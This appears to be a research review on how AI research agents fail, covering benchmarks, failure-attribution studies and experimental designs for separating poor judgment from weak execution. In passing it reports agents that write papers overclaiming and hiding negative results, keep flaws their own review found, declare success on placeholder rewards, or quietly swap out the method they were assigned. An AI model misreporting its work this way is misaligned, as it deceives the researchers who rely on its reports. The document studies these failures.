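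Comparing each agent's long and short runs gives weak evidence against the idea that errors accumulate over time. Long runs should have looked worse because harder projects take longer, but better because careful agents also take longer. GPT-5.6 Sol had unlimited time, but its median run lasted only 2.9 hours and it stopped well short of the scientists' standard, so many of its runs may have ended too early.

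### Hints that made results worse

Two studies from 2025 ran the same agent with and without a supplied idea. They used models that are now old, but their comparison is more direct than the one in *Into the Unknown*, which gave every agent a direction.

*InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) took 20 tasks from published work on language models and removed each paper's main innovation from the code. It scores agents on a scale where a simple baseline gets about 0 and the paper's own solution gets about 80. Claude Sonnet 4 tried the tasks once with its own ideas and once with a description of the paper's solution. Wu and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher who followed the description would score about 80.

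| Type of task | Own idea | With the paper's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a loss (what training minimizes) | 13.0 | 22.7 |
| Designing a reward for reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 15.1 |
| Constructing data | 25.5 | 15.2 |
| Filtering data | 30.9 | 16.9 |
| Augmenting data | 22.7 | 1.0 |
| Building a scaffold | 36.6 | 21.0 |
| Weighted average | 24.0 | 13.9 |

Giving the agent the right idea lowered its average score by about ten points. The idea helped in loss and reward design, where Wu and colleagues think the hard part is inventing the method. In the data tasks, the agent tried to copy the paper's solution exactly, and small mistakes in its training scripts seriously hurt the results. The methods it devised itself were simpler, and it could get them to work.

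*MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result in seven machine-learning competitions. An agent based on GPT-4o closed 5.4% of the gap between a baseline and the best human entry with its own ideas, 3.5% with a human idea from a leading competitor or paper, and 7.1% with an idea from another AI system. But the agent's lower average with human ideas than with its own is due entirely to the rainfall-prediction competition. Without that competition, the averages are −1.6% for the agent's own ideas, 2.1% for the human ideas and 1.7% for the AI-generated ones. The study therefore can't show whether human ideas helped or hurt, although the agent stayed far below the best human entry even with them.

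Agents do better with a supplied idea when it is easy to carry out. In the Taste-Bench advice experiment, a small coding agent completed 39% of its tasks with correct advice and 15% without it, though the advice often amounted to part of a short working solution.

The amount of detail in the hint should also matter. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) uses tasks from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The agent has to reproduce the speedup from one record to the next, and the benchmark includes hints at several levels of abstraction. If an agent succeeds with detailed instructions but not with a general description, it can write the code but can't make the smaller design decisions. If it fails even with detailed instructions, the problem is more likely execution.

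### Why a good idea can look worthless

Poor judgment could still be the main problem even though agents do badly in these results when given good ideas, because an agent gains little from a good idea it can't carry out.

A factorial design, which tests every combination of two or more factors, makes this clear. The factors here are whether the project uses the agent's own idea or a supplied one, and whether the agent or a human expert carries it out. The numbers below are invented and give each result as a percentage of the gain that human researchers achieved.

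| Invented results | Agent carries it out | Expert carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own idea | 10% | 15% |
| Supplied idea | 20% | 100% |

An evaluator who tests only the agent sees only the left column, where supplying the idea adds 10 points but leaves the project 80 points short. The evaluator might conclude that the agent's judgment is nearly as good as a human's and that execution is the main problem.

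The right column contradicts this. When an expert does the work, the agent's idea yields 15% and the supplied idea yields 100%, so the agent's idea was very poor. An evaluator who saw only the top row would make the opposite mistake and conclude that execution hardly matters, because replacing the agent with an expert adds only 5 points there. With the supplied idea, the same change adds 80 points.

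The effect of one factor depends on the other, which statisticians call an interaction. Its size is

(100 − 15) − (20 − 10) = 75 points.

Most of the possible improvement appears only when both the idea and the execution are good, so no single comparison can show how much of the shortfall each one causes. One fair way to divide it is to average the gain from improving each one first and the gain from improving it second. The idea then accounts for (10 + 85)/2 = 47.5 points of the 90-point shortfall, and execution for (5 + 80)/2 = 42.5.

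The results would be different if the agent had only one weakness. If that weakness were judgment, the agent would do as well as the expert with either idea. For example, both might score 15% with the agent's idea and 100% with the supplied one. If it were execution, an expert would do as well with the agent's idea as with the supplied one.

In the invented table, the agent also gets two thirds of the available value out of its own idea (10 of 15) but only a fifth out of the supplied one (20 of 100). This could happen if agents sensibly choose ideas they can carry out, as Claude Sonnet 4 may have done in InnovatorBench. An agent's modest ideas may then partly reflect its weak execution, and its choices could improve once its coding does, even without better taste.

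Weak execution can also make it harder to train a model to have better ideas. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a system that scores a model's ideas by how well they work when another agent carries them out. Many promising ideas failed because the agent couldn't implement them, which added noise to the training signal. A model trained this way might learn to avoid ambitious ideas that a better programmer could have made work.

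A single implementation gives an uncertain measure of an idea, even when a capable agent writes it. In *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote independent programs for the same ideas on 31 tasks that involved classifying rows of data. When agents reimplemented the idea behind a program selected for doing well, the new programs scored about 0.4 accuracy points lower on average. This difference is small, and one task may account for much of it. But these programs are simple, and a project that trains a large model offers many more ways to implement a good idea badly.

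### Adding the length of the run

The two-factor design still can't separate poor coding from weakness at long tasks, because an expert is better at both. Separating them requires varying a third factor, whether the agent works in one continuous run or in short segments. In the segmented version, a new copy of the agent takes over every few hours, with an empty context window and good notes on the work so far. Both versions get the same total budget.

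The three views predict different results for the agent. The percentages in this table are again invented, and are for an agent that codes well.

| View | Own idea, one run | Own idea, segments | Supplied idea, one run | Supplied idea, segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents lack judgment | 10% | 12% | 80% | 85% |
| Agents are weak at long tasks | 10% | 75% | 20% | 85% |
| Taste is a long-horizon ability | 10% | 25% | 50% | 85% |

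If agents lack judgment, splitting the run into segments will hardly help, because a fresh copy of the agent will choose as badly as the old one. A supplied idea will rescue the project whether or not the run is split. If agents are instead weak at long tasks, splitting the run should help a great deal, and the agent's own ideas should then turn out nearly as good as the supplied ones.

On the third view, both changes help. Fresh copies avoid the damage from accumulated work, but they can't predict which direction will succeed after several days, so the supplied idea remains much better. A simple mixture of poor judgment and weakness at long tasks would produce the same pattern. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would also have to vary how long it takes to find out whether an idea works. The third view predicts that when this takes an hour or less, the agent's own ideas will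 do nearly as well as supplied ones, whereas they should remain worse if agents simply lack judgment.

All four results could also be low. If an agent has a good idea, short segments and good notes but still gets only 20%, it probably lacks the technical skill to carry out the project. None of the three views covers this case, but Wu and colleagues' results with Claude Sonnet 4 look much like it.

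The notes are the hardest part to get right. If a person writes that an experiment was too small to be conclusive, the next copy of the agent gets some of that person's judgment along with the facts. The notes should list what the agent ran, what it found and which options remain open, with no indication of which result to trust. If the agent writes its own notes, it may pass on its mistakes. The relaunches in *Into the Unknown* resembled new segments, but each continued in the same workspace, with any faulty checks the agent had left there.

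An expert who carries out an agent's weak idea may quietly improve it, which would make the agent's judgment look better than it is. Experiments that use experts this way therefore need a safeguard too. Jaffe and Sherburn faced this problem with their coder and had another model monitor it.

### Which combinations researchers have tested

No existing study covers all four combinations of idea and execution on the same problems.

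| Study | Agent's idea, agent's work | Supplied idea, agent's work | AI idea, expert's work | Human idea, expert's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InnovationEval (Owen and Bye) | 15% (Sol), no gain (Fable 5) | Below 100% (Fable 5 with the paper) | Not tested | 100% by definition |
| *Into the Unknown* (Welleck) | Not tested | 0 of 135 papers met all conditions | Not tested | Not tested |
| InnovatorBench (Wu and colleagues) | 24.0 | 13.9 | Not tested | About 80 |
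| MLRC-Bench (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.4% | 3.5% | Not tested | 100% by definition |
| Ideation-execution study (Si and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | 3.4 out of 10 | 4.0 out of 10 |

The largest gap is in the fourth column of the table, where an expert carries out an AI's idea. Only Si and colleagues tested this, and they found no statistically significant difference between finished projects based on an old model's ideas and those based on human ideas. If the same were true of current models, the invented 15% would be far too low, and poor execution would explain more of the failures. But the human ideas in that study were ordinary ones, not proven successes like SDPO.

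Researchers have also only partly tested the third factor. Samanta and colleagues got better results by giving each investigation to a fresh agent, and crashes in the shadow evaluations restarted the agents several times. Neither study combined fresh starts with a supplied idea.

A full test would take a lot of computing and human time. If a change raised an agent's success rate from 20% to 40%, researchers would need about 80 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting it in a simple comparison of two conditions. Four agent conditions would take about 320 runs, or almost a million GPU-hours at 3,000 per run. The two expert conditions would add 160 human projects, and projects in Si and colleagues' study took about 100 hours each. Graded scores and smaller projects would both reduce these numbers.

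Starting with ResearchGym would be cheaper. Researchers could rerun its five projects, either continuously or in segments, and give the agent the published method that Garikaparthi and colleagues withheld from each one. At 12 hours and $10 of model use per run, ten runs of each project in each of the four agent conditions would cost about $2,000, plus computing time.

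## Which mistake comes first in failed research runs

Testing every combination of ideas and run lengths would take hundreds of new runs. Researchers can instead read the logs of runs that have already failed to find the mistake that ruined each one. They call this failure attribution, and they usually look for the earliest error from which the run did not recover. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that a log may contain hundreds of steps, yet a single early decision may have caused the failure.

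Readers often can't tell from the finished paper which mistake came first. An agent that picked a bad method after misreading a small experiment could write almost the same paper as one that picked it because compaction had erased a better result from its context.

*HPFA* (2026) defines the root cause of a failed run as the earliest step whose replacement can lead to success. Testing a step means keeping the steps before it, replacing it with a different one, and letting the agent redo everything after it. Studies of research agents usually skip this rerun, and a person or a model instead reads the log and estimates where the run went wrong.

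### Failures in 800 research runs

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) annotates many more runs than the shadow evaluations or ResearchGym. Its benchmark, AutoResearchEval, has 100 tasks from published papers in seven fields, such as chemistry and geophysics. In 70 of them, the agent is told what the field believed and what remained unexplained, and has to investigate without a score to guide it. The other 30 have a measurable target. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 mini, tried each task once with a four-hour limit, which produced 800 runs averaging 92 steps.

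Experts first read complete runs and wrote down every failure they noticed, then grouped these into 45 patterns. Three of them labeled 50 runs independently and refined the definitions over five rounds, until their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is how often two annotators agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by luck. A Claude Opus 5 agent then labeled all 800 runs, with access to the code, data and logs. On the 50 runs, it agreed with the experts on 92.1% of individual labels. Most patterns are absent from most runs, so chance alone would give about 68%, and kappa was 0.75. A model that read only the transcript reached 0.53.

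The judge found 12,712 failures, or about 16 different patterns per run.

| Stage | Patterns defined | Share of failures | Most common pattern (share of runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 6 | 12.6% | Measure doesn't fit the research question (68.1%) |
| Literature search | 6 | 9.9% | Search stops too early (54.9%) |
| Experiments | 8 | 14.1% | Code differs from the described method (72.1%) |
| Analysis | 7 | 21.2% | Method doesn't support the conclusion (77.5%) |
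| Writing | 4 | 15.1% | Paper overclaims and hides negative results (78.1%) |
| Self-review | 6 | 14.1% | Agent finds a serious flaw but doesn't fix it (82.5%) |
| Several stages | 8 | 13.0% | Right result for the wrong reason (43.8%) |

These shares can't show where runs first went wrong, because Fei and colleagues count every failure. An agent that picks an unsuitable measure while planning may then draw an unsupported conclusion, overstate it in the abstract and note the flaw in its review. That one mistake and its consequences add four failures to the table, three of them late.

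The judge's instructions also affected the distribution. Its report on each run normally had to list at least ten problems with the experiments, four with the literature search and three with each of the other main stages. If a report fell short, the judge had to try again and find at least five more. With these quotas, almost any run will seem to have failures at every stage. The quotas don't explain why analysis has the largest share, though, since its quota was among the lowest.

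The judge had ten problems to look for in the experiments, but crashes, broken files and similar engineering faults made up only 7.9% of all failures. Gradual goal drift appeared in 7.8% of runs, and Fei and colleagues note that most agents with the wrong goal had it from the start. Drift can also happen in a short run. In one that took about 27 minutes, a Qwen3.7-Max agent got a usable result from a simulation, decided that its measure was flawed, built a second simulation, judged it too slow and ended without an answer.

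The planning failures are less clear evidence that agents lack judgment than they seem, because the judge knew what the original paper had measured and the agent usually did not. In one task about small firms adopting digital technology, the original paper reported a prediction error, while the agent compared adoption rates across firm sizes. The judge called the agent's measure unsuitable, although another researcher might have considered it reasonable. The list of patterns also has no entry for lost context, so if an agent forgot its plan, the judge would probably record that its code differed from the described method.

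### Do agents fail to check their own path?

Fei and colleagues attribute most of the failures to a missing "metacognitive loop". They mean that agents don't check their claims against their evidence, revise results that fail this check, or ask whether their approach was sound.

One agent had to find out whether a simple model could predict a building's heating and cooling needs as well as a neural network. The simple model's error was 22.4% lower, but the network had hardly learned anything, since it explained less than 8% of the variation in the data. In its own review, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable", but it still opened the abstract with it. Retraining the network or adding a basic comparison would have taken one line of code.

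Lost context can't easily explain why the agent left the flaw in place, because it had just written the criticism. The instructions may explain part of it. Agents were told to finish by rereading the paper and adding a review that named its weakest point, but this last step did not mention revising the paper. The shadow evaluations are better evidence, since those agents had many rounds of revision and still did not repair their papers.

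Fei and colleagues also conclude that the problem lies in the models, not the scaffolds, because all eight combinations of model and scaffold failed in similar ways. But six of the eight models ran in Claude Code, and no model ran in more than one scaffold. The scaffolds may have shared a weakness, such as letting an agent submit a paper that its own review had rejected.

### Six failure modes and two that resist sorting

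Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, show more closely how one mistake leads to another. They had language models try to turn four machine-learning ideas into finished papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro did most of the planning and evaluation, and Claude Code ran the experiments with 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4.1. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper on detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), and a conference for AI-written research accepted it.

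Trehan and Chopra describe six failure modes but don't divide them into judgment and coherence. Their examples suggest the following division.

| Failure mode | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Weak scientific taste | A plan used one random seed, too few to rule out luck | Judgment |
| Too little domain knowledge | The agent tested its idea against a baseline 95% below the published level | Judgment |
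| Overexcitement | The agent declared success when its rewards were only placeholders | Mostly judgment |
| Loss of memory and context | The agent made up new settings instead of using those in the plan | Coherence |
| Defaults from training data | The agent kept reinstalling an outdated library | Unclear |
| Implementation drift | The agent replaced a slow method with a simpler one | Unclear |

Overexcitement is mostly, but not entirely, a matter of judgment. The evaluating agent often read the coding agent's summary instead of the raw results, and a misleading summary can lead even an evaluator with good judgment to the wrong verdict.

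The agent's use of the outdated library is harder to classify. It had instructions to use a different one, but it may have lost track of them in a long context or followed a habit from training instead. Trehan and Chopra moved the instructions closer to the point where the agent needed them. It still returned to the old library whenever something else broke, which makes forgetting less likely.

Implementation drift was a main problem in all three failed attempts, and one of them shows why it is hard to classify as either poor research taste or weakness at long tasks. The idea in that attempt was to combine a model of an unpredictable environment with a planner that searches through possible futures.

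1. The plan allowed six hours on one GPU, although an expert had warned that the method would need a lot of computing.
2. The planner handled one input at a time, but the training code sent it many at once. After an hour, training had completed less than 1% of the required steps.
3. The runs hit their time limit, and the agent replaced the planner with a simpler standard method.
4. The plan had also chosen a test environment so easy that both the new method and the baseline avoided every fatal mistake, so the comparison could not show which was better.

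The plan was unrealistic, which is a failure of judgment, and the second step was a programming error. In the third step, the agent abandoned the idea it was supposed to test, which looks like drift on a long task. A reader who starts from the final code will blame this third step. But the easy test would have made the result worthless even if the agent had kept the planner, and a harder test alone would still have tested the wrong method. Probably no single correction would have saved the project, so its failure may have no root cause under the definition in *HPFA*. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) similarly counts a step as decisive only if correcting it would turn failure into success.

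Trehan and Chopra list memory loss as a main problem only in the attempt that succeeded. This is weak evidence that agents can succeed despite memory loss, because there were only four ideas and the researchers identified failure modes by observation, without counting them. People also stopped most of the failing experiments, so the agents had little chance to recover.

### Similar scores from different weaknesses

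In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculated where runs succeeded or failed instead of using human or model judges. They ran each of seven models three times on each of 36 optimization tasks, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. A program scored every version an agent saved. From these records, they calculated three measures between 0 and 1. Solution framing is high if the agent finds a strong solution early. Execution is high if its versions run correctly. Feedback control is high if the agent keeps its best result and recovers quickly when a change makes things worse.

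| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0.663 | 0.652 |
| Solution framing | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| Execution | 0.958 | 0.889 |
| Feedback control | 0.858 | 0.920 |
| Scored versions per run | 10.1 | 2.5 |
| Share of best score reached by the first version | 45% | 84% |
| Credit for recovering from setbacks | 61% | 32% |

The two models got nearly the same final score in different ways. Gemini started with a good solution and hardly improved it, while GPT-5.5 started with a weaker one and made many more attempts. Gemini's higher feedback score is misleading, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Gemini made so few attempts that it seldom had a setback, and when it did, it recovered less well than GPT-5.5. Both models stopped after little more than an hour on average.

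The main weakness also varied with the type of task. In GPU programming, framing scored 0.370 and execution 0.850, the lowest of the four types. In model development, which is closest to ordinary machine-learning research, the agents could almost always produce code that ran (0.985 for execution) but had trouble keeping their gains (0.743 for feedback control).

In one model-development run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to choose training data that would make a small model better at following instructions. By its own account, it tested an early selection on 50 questions and saw the score rise from 0.48 to 0.52. With so few questions, luck alone moves the score by about 0.07. The agent spent six more rounds trying to repeat the gain before a test on 541 questions showed that training had made the model worse. Its first mistake was to trust a noisy result early in the run, which was a failure of experimental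 taste.

The framing score measures judgment only indirectly, because it depends on the best score so far. An excellent idea with a slow implementation therefore looks like a poor idea. This would matter most in GPU programming, where execution was weakest.

### The first mistake depends on the task

In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to asking which mistake came first. They studied agents that search the web to answer difficult questions, using 300 problems from each of several benchmarks. GPT-4.1 and human experts assigned every failed run to one of four causes: poor exploration, faulty use of tools, faulty synthesis of the evidence, or reaching the length limit. They labeled each run by the earliest stage at which the error became unrecoverable. If an agent followed a wrong lead and later misread a page about it, only the wrong lead counted.

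On BrowseComp, where the agent has to identify something from several vague clues, mistakes in exploration caused about 78% of failures. On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, they caused about 6%, and more of the failures came from synthesis.

The number of plausible directions probably explains much of this difference, since an agent has few chances to choose a bad direction when the next step is obvious. Zhou and colleagues ran each question five times and measured how similar the agents' search queries were, with 1 meaning identical. On BrowseComp, similarity fell from 0.53 in the first round to 0.16 in the third, while on GAIA it stayed above 0.54.

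They also tested a remedy in which the agent proposed up to five leads, investigated them separately and compared the evidence before committing to one. On a small subset of BrowseComp, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-122B from 46.7% to 60.0%, which suggests that early commitment caused some failures. But taking the answer with the highest stated confidence from five ordinary runs gave almost the same accuracy (58.3%), so much of the gain may have come from extra attempts.

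These tasks are information searches whose answers already exist, and an agent can abandon a wrong lead after a few searches, so the 78% can't serve as an estimate for research. The method still applies to research, as does the warning that poor judgment will look rare on a benchmark with one obvious path. Open-ended research has many plausible directions, so in this respect it resembles BrowseComp more than GAIA.

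### Why a label is not proof

Annotators can disagree about the first mistake even when they agree about what happened. Zhou and colleagues report no measure of agreement, and Fei and colleagues are less confident in labels about an agent's reasoning than in labels based on a file or a number. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that model judges reach at most about 14% accuracy at finding the decisive step in a failed run on the Who&When benchmark.

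The labeling rules also favor early mistakes. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs a model to prefer the earliest of several similar candidates and to blame a repeated bad strategy on the step that introduced it. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), a model rereads the log several times, and in later passes it may change its answer only to an earlier step. These rules prevent the model from mistaking consequences for causes. But early steps in a research project are mostly choices of direction, while lost context tends to cause problems later, so the rules will tend to attribute failures to poor judgment.

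A deeper problem is that a mistake is "unrecoverable" only if the agent would have failed whatever it did next, or at least whatever it was likely to do, and a single failed run can't show that. *DeFA* (2026) has a model judge whether a correct step would have turned failure into success, but the model only reads the log and doesn't test the correction.

One of Fei and colleagues' own cases shows how uncertain these judgments can be. An agent was scored on its average across six problems. Five scores lay between −2.4 and 0.9, but the sixth was −12.1. The agent tried once more to improve the sixth, concluded that it lacked the data, and instead raised another score from 0.38 to 0.79. This added only 0.07 to the average, while raising the sixth score halfway to zero would have added 1.0. Fei and colleagues call this misallocated effort, but the agent was right to move on if the data really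 were insufficient, and it's unclear from the log whether they were.

### Rerunning from the suspected step

Only a rerun can confirm which mistake caused the failure. A researcher restores the files, the agent's context and the remaining budget to their state at the suspected step, changes the choice, and lets the agent continue. The researcher also reruns from the same step without the change, because a second attempt might succeed anyway. Both versions need many repeats.

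The new choice has to be one that a competent researcher could have made with the information available at that step. Otherwise, an evaluator could replace the first step of almost any failed project with a plan that would have worked, and almost every failure would look like poor judgment at the start.

Changing the agent's choice can show that the choice caused the failure, but not why the agent made it. To find out why, the researcher needs a third version of the run, in which they restore everything the agent had forgotten and let it choose again. The results below are invented.

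| Continuation from the suspected step | Successes if the agent lacked judgment | Successes if it had lost a result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Better direction imposed | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Full record restored, agent chooses again | 3 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

Making the agent follow the better direction helps equally whether it chose badly with all the facts or had lost an important fact. Only the last row distinguishes these two cases.

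In a simpler rerun, Li and colleagues continued the same partial solution in two ways from near the middle of a run. One agent kept its memory, while the other started fresh after the team erased its context, its notes and the comments in its code. Across 32 tasks, the next version scored higher with memory for six of the seven models, with average gains ranging from 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0. Kimi K2.7 Code scored 0.013 lower with memory.

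Individual cases show that memory can both prevent and cause a bad choice. On a sorting task, GPT-5.5 had learned that one approach performed poorly and had moved on. The copy without memory went straight back to that approach because it had lost this result, though its choice looked like poor taste. On a GPU task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had tried a strong algorithm once, found it slow and given it up. The agent that remembered this stayed with a weaker method, while the copy without memory tried the strong algorithm again, implemented it correctly and overtook the agent with memory.

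Each case is a single comparison, so luck may have contributed. Erasing everything also removes more than ordinary compaction does. Li and colleagues changed what the agents remembered but not the direction they took, so they tested only part of the explanation.

A full test with 60 continuations would cost only about $500 on these tasks, since a complete GPT-5.5 run costs about $16.50 and each continuation would be half a run. A program could score them all. The personas agent in the shadow evaluations spent about $1,000 on its model, so 60 continuations from its early choice of method would cost up to $60,000, and experts would have to grade 60 papers.
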